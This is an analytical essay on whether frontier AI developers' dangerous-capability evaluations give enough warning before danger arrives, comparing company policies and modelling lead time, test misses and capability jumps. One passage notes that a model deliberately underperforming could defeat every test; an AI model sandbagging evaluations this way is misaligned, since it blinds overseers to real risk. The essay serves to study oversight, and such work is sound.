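# Testing claims that dangerous-capability evaluations will give enough warning time

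## The claim that capability tests will flag danger in time

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could carry out, or seriously help someone carry out, an act such as a biological or cyber attack. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests during training and before release. Three of them, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, have published policies on what they will do if a model does well enough on the tests. They commit to tightening their security, limiting what users can get from the model, or pausing work on it.

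These policies depend on early warning, because stronger safeguards can take months to build and a test that detects a dangerous ability only on the day it appears is of limited use. The developers have therefore said that their tests will give warning early enough to act before the danger arrives, though the wording differs between companies and has changed over the years. People outside the evaluation teams who want to check this claim first need to know exactly what the companies have said.

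### What the tests measure and what they trigger

Some of the tests are quite harmless in themselves. In version 2.2 of its safety policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company undertook to test whether a model could complete, on its own, a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software engineering tasks. One such task might be to find out why an online shop's program charges some customers twice, and to repair it without breaking anything else. An automatic check then establishes whether the repair works. If the model repairs 31 of 50 such programs, it scores 62 percent. (The shop and the score are invented. Anthropic named the type of task but no pass mark.)

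Tests for biology or hacking often have the same form, though some score people instead of the model. OpenAI's first safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), sketches trials in which trained biologists work with either a search engine alone or a search engine and the model. The result is the difference in performance between the two groups.

A score also depends on how hard the testers try to bring out the most a model can do, through prompting, tools or further training. This effort is called elicitation. The model that repaired 31 programs might repair 38 with better tools. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use.

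The danger threshold is the capability level at which a developer says stronger safeguards are needed. Google calls it a "critical capability level", Anthropic has called it a "Capability Threshold", and OpenAI calls it "High", with a further level, "Critical", above that. An alert threshold is a lower level, set to give warning before a model reaches the danger threshold, and the gap between the two is the safety buffer. Anthropic's software tasks worked as an alert threshold. Anthropic was concerned about a model that could automate AI research, and a model that could not yet do a day's ordinary programming was clearly short of that. Anthropic aimed to have stronger security in place, or nearly so, by the time a model could do the tasks.

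The safeguards come in two broad kinds. Security measures protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. Deployment measures control what users can get out of the model by training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring for misuse, and giving access only to trusted customers.

### How the developers have worded the claim

The most exact wording came from Google DeepMind in 2024. Version 1.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* set out Google's aim to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning (further training that adapts an already trained model). Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. By Google's rough estimate, a sixfold increase corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large.

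A model keeps improving between rounds of tests, and Google proposed to allow for this by choosing suitably easy tests. According to a footnote, the early warning evaluations would be ones that Google was "confident will be passed" before the model came within 6x in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of the danger threshold. A model that failed them in one round should therefore still be below the danger threshold at the next. Somebody with access to the dates could show this prediction to be false. Google did hedge it. The company called the framework "exploratory", described the testing interval as an aim, and planned to have the framework fully running only by early 2025. If a model reached the alert threshold before the safeguards were ready, Google would put further deployment or development on hold, or add other protocols, such as more precise tests.

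Two years later, version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still mentions a safety buffer, but its description of the testing procedure no longer gives the buffer's size, in compute or in months, or sets a testing interval. Its alert thresholds are "designed to flag when a CCL may be reached" before the next full assessment (a CCL is a critical capability level). Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, and repeats the assessment for later versions if it judges that their abilities have grown enough to matter. The company can also move the alert thresholds as a precaution when fast progress has made the buffer too small. It can move them after a model has reached the alert threshold, too, if staff judge that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the danger threshold.

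Anthropic had made a similar change earlier. According to the changelog in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company began in September 2023 with a three-month testing interval and a sixfold buffer. In version 2.0, of October 2024, it lengthened the interval to six months, or a fourfold increase in effective compute if that came sooner, and dropped the figure for the buffer. Anthropic had found that testing every three months pushed its teams towards frequent evaluations at the expense of thorough ones. It dropped the buffer figure because it thought the science of evaluations was not yet mature enough to predict the right size confidently.

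In version 2.2, of May 2025, Anthropic still kept the fourfold and six-month triggers. It aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month of a trigger, and it asked staff for informal forecasts of how much results would improve before the next round. If the company could not show that a model was far enough below a danger threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. This rule puts the burden of proof on the company, and it may protect people better than a figure for the buffer would.

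Anthropic then rewrote the policy in February 2026. In version 3.4, of July 2026, Anthropic states that it cannot currently give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a risk threshold. It promises a public Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than those already analysed. These are deadlines for reporting what Anthropic has found, so it could meet them all without having had any advance warning.

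OpenAI is the developer that used the phrase "lead time". In its December 2023 framework, it planned to forecast risks so that it could "develop lead times on safety and security measures", and noted that many safeguards "require adequate lead time to implement". It would test as often as needed, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. It did not say how much lead time is adequate. The only length of warning in the document is six months, in a hypothetical scenario. In that scenario, staff discover a better prompting technique, project that a model will reach the Critical level for cyber attacks once its training ends, and stop the training until safeguards are ready.

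The 2025 version instead emphasizes OpenAI's investment in tests that give "high precision and high recall" indications of whether a system has reached a threshold. Recall is the share of real crossings that the tests pick up, and precision is the share of positive results that are real crossings. OpenAI gave no number for either. Both measure how well tests detect a threshold that a model has already reached, not whether they give advance warning. Elsewhere, OpenAI does look ahead, saying it will start work on safeguards if a system "appears likely to cross" a threshold. Zach Stein-Perlman, an outside critic, found the new version's structure more sensible than the old one's, but he objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the framework's sections on safeguards generally leave out the level of assurance, so that it "isn't much of a commitment".

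In that version, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in an upcoming model called Astra. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the update as something the company "will" do, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting was under way. (A separate Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to meet new legal duties, left the older document as "the foundation".) No replacement for the older document seems to have come out by early December 2026. The expectation was only about updating a document,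 but it did concern being ready in time, and events appear to have overtaken it.

Anthropic's reasons for dropping the figures have some merit, since tests go out of date quickly and a number that nobody can justify may give false comfort. But a company can change its tests every month and still promise a certain number of weeks' notice. Anthropic's argument supports flexibility about method, but on the length of the warning, it amounts to an admission that in 2024 nobody knew how much warning the tests would give.

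### Five dates

"In time" needs a definition, and five dates are enough to supply one:

1. The capability becomes measurable. From this day on, a properly run test would come out above the alert threshold.
2. The developer runs the test.
3. The developer raises the flag, having marked the results and accepted what they mean.
4. The danger arrives.
5. The response is complete, with the protective measures in place and working.

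Lead time is the time from the flag to arrival, and is negative if the flag comes after arrival. Response time is the time from the flag until the protective action is in place. Usable lead time is lead time minus response time, and "enough warning" means that usable lead time is above zero.

Here is an invented case, in which "arrival" means that the developer's model reaches the danger threshold.

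| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| The capability becomes measurable | 1 March |
| The developer runs the test | 12 April |
| The developer raises the flag | 3 May |
| The model reaches the danger threshold | 30 August |
| Stronger security is in place | 15 October |

The lead time is 119 days, but the response took 165 days, so the usable lead time is 119 − 165 = −46 days. The company held a dangerous model behind the old security for more than six weeks, even though it could truthfully announce that its tests had given almost four months' warning.

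Usable lead time is (arrival − flag) − (response complete − flag). The flag date cancels out, leaving arrival minus response complete, so an earlier flag helps only if it makes people start work earlier. In the invented case, it might have. Six weeks passed before anyone ran the test, and another three before anyone raised the flag. If the flag had gone up on 1 March, the same 165 days of work would have ended on 13 August, 17 days before the danger arrived.

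Arrival can also mean the moment when people who would misuse the capability can get it. If the company in the example keeps its model from the public until 15 November, the usable lead time to that date is a positive 31 days. Both results are correct, so a claim of timely warning means little unless it is clear which arrival the speaker means. Which arrival matters most depends partly on the threshold. For a model at the High level, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before external release, so the date of access matters most. At the Critical level, it requires safeguards during development, so lead time should be measured to the date when the model itself becomes capable.

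A developer can gain lead time by stopping training or holding back a release, so it might argue that it does not need much warning. But this delays only its own model. A thief may steal the weights, or a competitor may release an equally capable model, before the developer's safeguards are ready. Competition also affects whether a company will delay at all. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

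### What would make the claim testable

Outsiders could test a warning claim if it specified the event, a minimum lead time, a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. The hit rate is the share of events that were flagged at least that far in advance, with events that had no earlier flag counted as misses. The false-alarm rate is the share of flags that were not followed by the event within a stated period. Both rates are necessary because a developer could avoid misses by flagging every model it trained.

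No developer has published anything like the full claim, which might read: "For nine in ten of our models that solve 80 percent of this fixed set of tasks, we will have raised a flag at least 120 days before they do so. At least two in three flags will be followed by such a model within a year."

| Policy | Named event | Minimum lead time | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, version 1.0 (2024) | Described in words | 6x effective compute or 3 months of fine-tuning | "Confident", no number | None |
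| Google, version 3.1 (2026) | Described in words | A buffer of no stated size | None | None |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Described in words | None; informal forecasts to the next round | None | None |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Described in words, partly in numbers | None | None | None |
| OpenAI, beta (2023) | Described in words | "Adequate", no number | None | None |
| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | Described in words, partly in numbers | None | "High recall", no number | "High precision", no number |

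Google's 2024 wording comes closest because it quantified the warning. But half of the promise is expressed in effective compute, which can be converted into time only by working out how fast a company's effective compute is growing.

The thresholds in the named-event column are less precise than they look. Google's 2024 threshold for biology is a model capable of "significantly enabling a non-expert" to develop known biological threats. OpenAI's is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice, compared with the tools available in 2021. Two competent people could disagree about whether the same model meets either threshold. The thresholds for AI research are more precise. OpenAI's Critical level includes a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. But OpenAI labels that a lagging indicator, so it would confirm that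 the level had been reached some months afterward. Anthropic's equivalent is a doubling of the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automated research, and the company says in its changelog that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Even a perfectly worded claim would be hard to test, because there are few dangerous thresholds and each developer crosses each one once. A system that warns in time for 60 percent of crossings would still catch three out of three about one time in five (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.22), so a short record with no misses is weak evidence of a high hit rate.

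### Who decides that the danger has arrived

Flood warnings are fairly easy to score because a river gauge records when a flood happens, whether or not anyone warned of it. Statisticians call this kind of independent record ground truth, and it usually doesn't exist for dangerous AI capabilities. The developer decides both when to raise the alarm and when the capability has emerged, often using the same tests.

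The policies openly leave the final judgment to the company, though outside experts comment at various points. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the policy, make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the company's leadership can accept or reject its recommendations on safeguards. Google warns that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

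This can cause trouble even when everyone acts in good faith. Suppose a model can do something dangerous, but weak elicitation keeps the testers from bringing it out. They raise no flag. They also don't record that the capability has arrived, because they rely on the same test result to recognise its arrival. Someone measuring from outside would count this as the worst kind of miss, but the company's own records would show nothing unusual.

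Astra shows how lead time calculated from assessment dates can mislead. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated the model as having reached that level. OpenAI attributed the change to more evidence and additional evaluations, and did not say that the model had become more capable in between. The 26 days between the two dates measure how long OpenAI took to decide, rather than how much warning it had. Astra may well have had the capability by 6 August, in which case the lead time was zero or negative.

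Caution also makes the record harder to interpret. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic treated a model as over the threshold whenever the company could not show that it was under, and it foresaw that a model might spend "a substantial period" in that state without being demonstrably close to the danger. This seems right to me as a way of protecting people, but it means the record doesn't distinguish a warning about a dangerous capability from the capability's arrival.

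[Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. The paragraph beginning "Caution blurs the record too" should be replaced by the one below, and the section continues from there.]

Caution also makes it harder to judge whether a warning came in time. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic treated a model as over the threshold whenever it could not show otherwise, and it foresaw that a model might spend "a substantial period" in that state without being demonstrably close to the danger. This is probably the right way to protect people, but it treats the warning and the arrival of the danger as one event. The company acts as if the danger were present from the day it can no longer rule it out, and nobody has to establish afterwards whether the danger was real or when it began.

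Moving an alert threshold can also make false alarms hard to count. When a model reaches the alert threshold but Google judges it still far from the danger threshold, Google may reasonably raise the alert threshold. But the first flag may have been a false alarm, and an outsider can count it only if Google keeps the old threshold, the date of the flag and the reason for the change on record.

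## How much warning a testing schedule can give in theory

Outsiders rarely see a developer's test results before a release, but they can calculate how much warning a testing schedule allows if the tests work as intended. To do this, they need the size of the safety buffer, the speed at which the developer's models improve, and the delays before anyone issues a warning. If the calculated lead time is close to zero, the claim of early warning is doubtful however good the tests are. We can conclude much less from a long lead time, because real tests can miss dangerous capabilities.

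### Turning a buffer into months

Suppose a developer's effective compute grows by a factor g each year, and its safety buffer is a factor B. After t years, effective compute has grown by g^t, so the developer's models get from the alert threshold to the danger threshold when g^t = B. Solving for t gives

t = ln B ÷ ln g years,

where ln is the natural logarithm. Some of that time passes before the flag goes up. A model may reach the alert threshold the day after a test and go unnoticed until the next one, and staff then need time to run the test and agree on what the results mean. Subtracting both delays leaves the lead time, measured to the day when the developer's own model reaches the danger threshold.

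Most of the inputs come from the first version of Anthropic's policy. Besides the 6x buffer and the three-month testing interval, Anthropic (2023) undertook to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute. For the growth rate, the current version has an illustrative figure. In a footnote, Anthropic supposes that computing power grows threefold in a year and that algorithms become three times as efficient, which together make 9x. With B = 6 and g = 9, the buffer lasts

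ln 6 ÷ ln 9 = 1.79 ÷ 2.20 = 0.815 years, or 9.8 months.

Subtracting three months for the testing interval and 1.5 months to test and decide leaves 5.3 months. The 1.5 months is an assumption, a little longer than the one-month target Anthropic set itself in 2025. The growth rate is also an assumption, since Anthropic gave 9x as an example, not a measurement.

This is the worst case. If a model is equally likely to reach the alert threshold on any day between two tests, the average wait for the next test is half the interval, and the average lead time is 6.8 months. The worst case is probably the better guide, because a developer crosses each danger threshold only once, so good and bad luck can't average out.

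Even 5.3 months, or about 161 days, may be too short. The invented company in the earlier example took 165 days to put stronger security in place, so with that much warning, its safeguards would be ready four days after the danger arrived.

In the same footnote, Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as fitting two years' growth at 9x into one year, which makes 81x. The buffer then lasts half as long, 4.9 months, but the delays stay the same, so the lead time shrinks by more than nine-tenths, from 5.3 months to 0.4, or about 12 days.

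Anthropic defines its danger threshold for automated AI research partly by a doubling of this kind, and it warns that such automation could make the other threats on its list "develop very quickly". Buffers that looked adequate for biological or cyber threats could therefore become too small around the time a developer crosses that threshold.

Better elicitation can use up a buffer too. Suppose that people outside the company discover a way of prompting its models that improves performance as much as doubling the training compute would. A model that seemed to be 6x short of the danger threshold is now only 3x short. At 9x growth, a 3x buffer lasts exactly six months, which leaves a lead time of 1.5 months. At 81x growth, it lasts three months and the lead time is minus 1.5 months, so the flag goes up six weeks after the danger has arrived. (The twofold gain is invented, and it comes on top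 of the steady improvement already included in g.)

Lead time also depends heavily on how the buffer compares with the testing interval. In 2024, Google gave the same figures for both, so a model just short of the alert threshold at one test could reach the danger threshold by the next, whatever the rate of growth. Taken literally, the schedule guaranteed no lead time, even if running the tests took no time. Google could still have had some lead time in practice, because its figure for the buffer was only a minimum.

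Anthropic deliberately made its buffer larger than its 4x testing interval so that training could safely continue during the tests. The difference between 4x and 6x is a factor of 1.5, which takes 2.2 months to cover at 9x growth. With the six-month interval that the company adopted in 2024, a 6x buffer would have left a worst-case lead time of 2.3 months at that rate, instead of 5.3.

### What current growth estimates imply

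Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, publishes estimates for both parts of effective compute. Its *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 4x to 6x.

The contribution of software is far less certain. Better algorithms and data reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho's best guess for this effect is 10x a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2x to 50x. Multiplied by 5x growth in computing power, this gives total growth of 50x a year, with a range from 10x to 250x. Two of the studies he collected had central estimates of 3x for software, which would give a total of 15x.

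For each rate, the table uses a 6x buffer, a three-month testing interval, and 1.5 months to test and decide. All times are in months.

| Growth per year | Source of the figure | Buffer lasts | Lead time | Lead time after a 2x elicitation gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9x | Anthropic's illustration | 9.8 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| 10x | Low end of Ho's interval | 9.3 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| 15x | Two studies with 3x for software | 7.9 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
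| 50x | Ho's best guess | 5.5 | 1.0 | −1.1 |
| 81x | Anthropic's illustration, doubled progress | 4.9 | 0.4 | −1.5 |
| 250x | High end of Ho's interval | 3.9 | −0.6 | −2.1 |

If Ho's best guess is right, the schedule gives one month's warning, which is unlikely to be enough for safeguards that take months to build. The warning falls to zero at a growth rate of about 119x a year, which is well within his range.

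Ho himself doesn't put much trust in the precise numbers. Companies seldom disclose how much computing power they used, and benchmark scores are an imperfect measure of capability. One critic argued that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than one of Ho's papers had estimated. There is also evidence that some software improvements bring larger gains when developers use more computing power. If so, slower growth in computing power would also slow the measured progress in software, and multiplying 5x by 10x may give a poor forecast even if both figures describe the recent past correctly.

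Epoch AI and AI companies may also define effective compute differently. Epoch AI bases its estimates largely on benchmark scores, while Anthropic proposed in 2023 to track measures such as a model's error in predicting text it had not seen in training. A company's 6x buffer might therefore last for more or less time than the table shows. The company could remove much of this doubt by publishing its own growth rate and the date when each model reached each multiple of effective compute.

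Since the newer policies give no buffer size, it is more useful to solve the formula for the required buffer, B = g^T, where T is the total delay in years, including the response time. For a company that needs 4.5 months to notice and decide and another 165 days to respond, T is 0.83 years. It would need a buffer of 6.2x at 9x growth, 25x at 50x, and 38x at 81x. An outsider could ask a developer whether its alert threshold is at least that far below the danger threshold.

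If arrival means that other people can build an equally dangerous model themselves, the relevant rate is instead how fast the computing power needed for a fixed level of capability falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, estimates that it falls roughly 16x to 60x a year. The estimate comes from lines fitted through the models that reached each level with the least training compute. At those rates, a group with a hundredth of the leader's computing power would catch up in roughly 13 to 20 months without buying more chips. Theft or a competitor's release could give others such a model sooner.

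### When the tests can miss

The calculation so far assumes that an AI model above the alert threshold always triggers the flag the first time anyone tests it. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) drops that assumption. Its mathematical model gives the likely delay before a flag, and the chance that no flag ever comes, for tests that cover some levels of danger better than others.

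The mathematical model places danger on a single scale, y. The AI system's true level at time t is y_t, which nobody can observe directly. The tests have a sensitivity r(y) at each level, which means that they detect danger within a narrow stretch of the scale, of width dy, with probability r(y) × dy if the system has reached that stretch. Tests for anything above the true level always come out negative. The evaluators report ŷ, the highest level that any test detected, which is a lower bound on y_t.

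For the reported level to be no higher than some value y, all the tests between y and y_t must have missed. Multiplying together the chances of a miss on every narrow stretch in between gives

P(ŷ ≤ y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to y_t.

If the sensitivity is a constant k, the integral is k × (y_t − y). Once the system is high on the scale, the report understates the danger by about 1/k on average.

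Substituting a threshold y* for y gives the chance that the tests have missed the crossing so far. If danger rises by one unit per time step, a system that crossed the threshold two steps ago is two units past it, and the chance that the tests have missed it is exp(−2k). The expected lag is the average delay among crossings that the tests eventually detect.

In the paper's main example, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 per unit reproduce the published results. Tests with a sensitivity of 2 detect the crossing half a step late on average and almost never miss it. Tests with a sensitivity of 0.5 are 1.5 steps late and miss it with probability exp(−0.5 × 5) = 0.08.

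Bova and colleagues then supposed that the evaluators lacked the resources to build good tests for high levels of danger, so sensitivity dropped to 0.1 above level 6. For the less sensitive tests, the chance of a miss rises to exp(−0.5 × 1 − 0.1 × 4) = 0.41. If the threshold is in the poorly tested range, both sets of tests usually miss it. For a threshold at level 8, for example, the chance of a miss is exp(−0.1 × 2) = 0.82.

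| Case | Sensitivity 2: lag in steps | Sensitivity 2: chance of a miss | Sensitivity 0.5: lag in steps | Sensitivity 0.5: chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sensitivity at all levels | 0.5 | Almost 0 | 1.5 | Just under 0.1 |
| Sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6 | Just under 0.5 | About 0.1 | 1.27 | 0.4 |
| Same drop, threshold in the poorly tested range | About 1 | Over 0.8 | About 1 | Over 0.8 |

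When the less sensitive tests' coverage gets worse, their lag falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27, so they seem faster. The lag falls because it counts only the crossings that the tests detect, and many of the slowest detections have become misses. Someone who saw only a developer's successful warnings could easily conclude that its testing had improved.

Moving the testing effort above the threshold doesn't solve the problem. When Bova and colleagues swapped the sensitivities so that the more sensitive tests began at level 6, the average lag grew by about one step, because a system could go from level 5 to level 6 almost unobserved. Evaluators also had little idea how close the system was to the threshold before it crossed. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend splitting a fixed budget between tests near the current level and tests for more severe dangers.

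In another simulation, competition led developers to spend less and less on new tests. The early tests kept working for a while, and the estimates even became more accurate, but a large error appeared just past the threshold. A good record at low levels of danger may therefore be weak evidence of accuracy at the next level up.

There are reasons to treat the numbers as illustrations. Real dangers don't lie on one scale, and a system may be dangerous because it combines several moderate abilities. The calculation also leaves out false alarms, so more sensitive tests are always better in it, whereas a real developer's tests might set off the alarm so often that staff stopped reacting. Bova and colleagues could not readily infer the tests' sensitivities from published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test AI systems.

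The formula also assumes that a miss on one test does not make a miss on the next more likely. This is doubtful, because weak elicitation can cause misses across a whole set of tests, and a system that deliberately underperforms may do so on all of them. The true chance of a miss could then be much higher than the formula gives, and more tests of the same kind would not reduce it much.

The most important limitation for a claim about early warning is that the tests detect a crossing only after it has happened, so a flag gives lead time only if the alert threshold is below the danger threshold. How much warning this buffer gives depends on how well the tests cover it. Suppose the alert threshold is at level 5 and the danger threshold at level 7, a buffer of two steps, and each test's sensitivity is the same at every level. The chance that no flag comes before the danger threshold is reached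 is then exp(−4) = 0.02 for the more sensitive tests and exp(−1) = 0.37 for the less sensitive ones. If safeguards take one step to put in place, the flag comes early enough 86 percent of the time with the more sensitive tests and 39 percent of the time with the less sensitive ones.

### Why an earthquake warning cannot wait for certainty

Earthquake warnings involve a similar choice between acting early and being sure. A warning system detects the first waves from a fault that has already begun to slip, and sends an alert that travels faster than the shaking. Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018), in *The limits of earthquake early warning*, calculated how much warning an ideal system could give, assuming it had no delays and always had the exact location and current size of the rupture (the part of the fault that is slipping).

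They did not assume that the system could predict how large the rupture would become. A rupture grows as it spreads along the fault, and recordings of earthquakes between magnitudes 4 and 8 suggest that large and small ones start in the same way. The system must therefore wait until the rupture is large enough, or close enough, to cause the level of shaking the user is worried about.

An earthquake warning system has to wait about 18 seconds, until it can tell that a magnitude 8 earthquake is developing, before it can warn someone 65 kilometres away of shaking above 10 percent of the acceleration of gravity. The waves that carry most of the strong shaking travel at about 3.5 kilometres a second, so they arrive less than a second later.

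A longer warning is possible if the rupture starts far away and moves towards the user. Minson and colleagues worked through a magnitude 8 earthquake that begins off the coast of northern California and spreads south towards San Francisco. For each level of shaking, given as a percentage of the acceleration of gravity, the table shows when the ideal system could alert the city and how long after the alert shaking of that strength would arrive.

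| Alert level | Alert goes out after about | Warning time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent (light) | 20 seconds | 48 seconds |
| 5 percent | 38 seconds | 33 seconds |
| 10 percent | 54 seconds | 19 seconds |
| 20 percent (very strong) | 67 seconds | 8 seconds |

Very strong shaking reaches the city about 75 seconds after the rupture starts. Someone who cares only about very strong shaking, but is willing to act on an alert for light shaking, would therefore have about 55 seconds instead of 8. Real systems have less time than this. In one of the paper's examples, the system needs two seconds to detect the earthquake and send the alert, and the user needs three seconds to act, which would leave only three of the eight seconds.

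The longer warning comes with many false alarms. After 20 seconds, the earthquake has only reached magnitude 7, and it is more likely to stop there or soon afterwards than to continue as far as San Francisco. A follow-up study, *The limits of earthquake early warning accuracy and best alerting strategy* (Minson, Baltay Sundstrom and colleagues, 2019), still found that sending alerts for expected shaking well below the level that causes damage was the best strategy overall, because it kept missed alerts to a minimum. This strategy suits users who lose little from a false alarm, such as a railway that can slow its trains and then speed them up again.

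An AI developer that sets its alert threshold far below the danger threshold also accepts more false alarms in exchange for more warning, but those false alarms may harm it more. Months of unnecessary security work are expensive, and a pause in training may let competitors get ahead. A developer also can't correct its threshold after a false alarm as easily as a seismologist can, because it has no ground truth to check the alarm against. However, a developer can stop training its model, an option that has no equivalent for earthquakes.

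### When a jump in capability would have the same effect

A sudden jump in AI capability could defeat a warning system, as a large earthquake does, if earlier tests gave no sign of the jump's size and it carried a model across the whole buffer between one test and the next. A jump equivalent to multiplying effective compute by J reduces a buffer of B to B ÷ J. If J is larger than B, a model can pass from below the alert threshold to above the danger threshold without triggering an alert. Much smaller jumps are enough to use up the lead time. With the 6x buffer and the delays assumed earlier, this takes a jump of 2.6x at 9x growth, or 1.4x at 50x growth.

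At least one jump has been larger than 6x. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, one of the first "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimated that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-4o, would have needed on the order of 10x more training compute to match o1 on three sets of science and mathematics questions. If a dangerous capability had improved as much, a model 8x short of the danger threshold, too far away to trigger an alert set at 6x, would have passed the danger threshold.

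According to Epoch AI, the best score on an index that combines many benchmarks has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without this kind of reasoning. A 6-point buffer would last a year at the slower rate but only about five months at the faster one.

OpenAI's own tests might still have caught such a jump. The company knew it was training a model in a new way and could have tested it at several stages, and the jump might then have looked more like a steep climb. Gains on mathematics questions may also be larger than gains in, say, laboratory work. How sudden a change appears depends partly on how often models are tested, and Bova and colleagues note that testing only a few widely spaced models can lead to such surprises.

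Anthropic wrote in 2023 that developers may overshoot a threshold they meant to stop short of, because they train models in discrete sizes. It therefore planned to test during training as well as afterwards. If a model turned out to have already passed the danger threshold, staff would immediately lock down access to its weights and consider deleting them.

Tests that score each step of a task can warn of a jump that tests of the whole task would miss. Imagine an attack that requires 20 steps to succeed. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes the whole attack 12 percent of the time (0.9^20). If its success rate per step rises to 98 percent, it completes the attack 67 percent of the time. Evaluators who record only completed attacks see a large jump. If they score each step, they see a modest improvement and can calculate how much a little more would raise the completion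 rate. METR has used partial scoring of this kind on difficult research tasks, giving models credit for reaching milestones.

A model's performance on the parts of a task gives some indication of how close it is to completing the whole. This is an important difference from earthquakes, where the start of a rupture seems unrelated to its final size. How accurately people can forecast from these partial results has to be judged from past forecasts.

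The comparison with earthquakes fits best when people outside the company discover a new technique for a model that is already on sale. The model's effective compute has not grown, so nothing prompts a new test, and the last scheduled one may have taken place the week before. In 2023, Anthropic planned that if it discovered it had underestimated a model on sale, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing customers for serious risks. Those steps could limit the damage, but they would come after the danger had arrived. If the developer had published the weights, it couldn't withdraw the model at all.

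Protection in advance would require a bigger buffer. Anthropic suggested in 2023 that more dangerous levels of capability might call for one, or for tests at every doubling of effective compute. At 50x growth, the company that needs 165 days to respond would need a buffer of 25x for the ordinary delays and another factor of 10 to absorb a jump like that of the first reasoning models, or about 250x in total. At the ordinary rate of growth, its models would reach that alert threshold about 17 months before they became dangerous. A company that wanted that much protection might do better to start work on the safeguards immediately instead of waiting for a test result.

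## Dating outbreaks after the fact

A calculated lead time assumes that the tests work and everyone keeps to the schedule. Measuring how much warning a real system gives requires dating past events. Public health researchers have done this for hundreds of disease outbreaks. For each one, they try to establish when it began, when anyone noticed, when the authorities heard about it and when the response was in place, then calculate the delays between those dates.

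In most of this work, the date of emergence is when the first patient falls ill. Nobody can detect the outbreak before then, so if arrival means emergence, the lead time is never positive and the researchers are measuring how late the flag was. An early flag can still help people the disease has not yet reached. AI developers promise more than this, namely to flag the danger before it arrives at all, but an outsider could check their promise in the same way, by collecting dates.

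### How long outbreaks go unnoticed

The best-known figures come from *Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection*, which Emily Chan and colleagues published in *PNAS* in 2010. They studied 281 outbreaks that the World Health Organization (WHO) had verified since 1996. Outbreaks took a median of 23 days to be discovered and 32 days to become public. One of the researchers later wrote, in a comment for MDedge's *Widespread infection outbreaks pose biggest detection challenge*, that the median time to discovery had fallen from 30 days in 1996 to 14 days in 2008. The same researcher cautioned that nobody yet had evidence that faster detection led to better outcomes.

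*Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) extended the record to 347 outbreaks. The median time to discovery was now 20 days, but outbreaks still took 32 days to become public. Discovery took 5 days in WHO's Western Pacific region and 27 in Africa. Improvement in the time to discovery had also slowed, from 7.3 percent a year in the 2010 study to 5.5 percent a year over the longer period.

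These figures depend on rules for choosing dates, because few outbreaks have a recorded beginning. Kluberg and colleagues dated the start of an outbreak to the earliest date on which a patient had symptoms or received medical care. They dated its discovery to the earliest of a dozen kinds of event, including a laboratory result, an announcement by a local official and a report on one of three informal disease-reporting services. A first medical visit is on both lists, so the calculated delay can be zero for an outbreak with no earlier date on record. The researchers thought their approximations were more likely to overstate the delays, and by a similar amount each year, which would distort the medians more than the trend.

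Discovery and public announcement need separate dates because people can withhold what they know. In 2003, the first reports of SARS came more than two months after the first cases were discovered, when more than 300 people in China already had the disease. An AI developer can take just as long to tell outsiders about a dangerous capability it has flagged internally.

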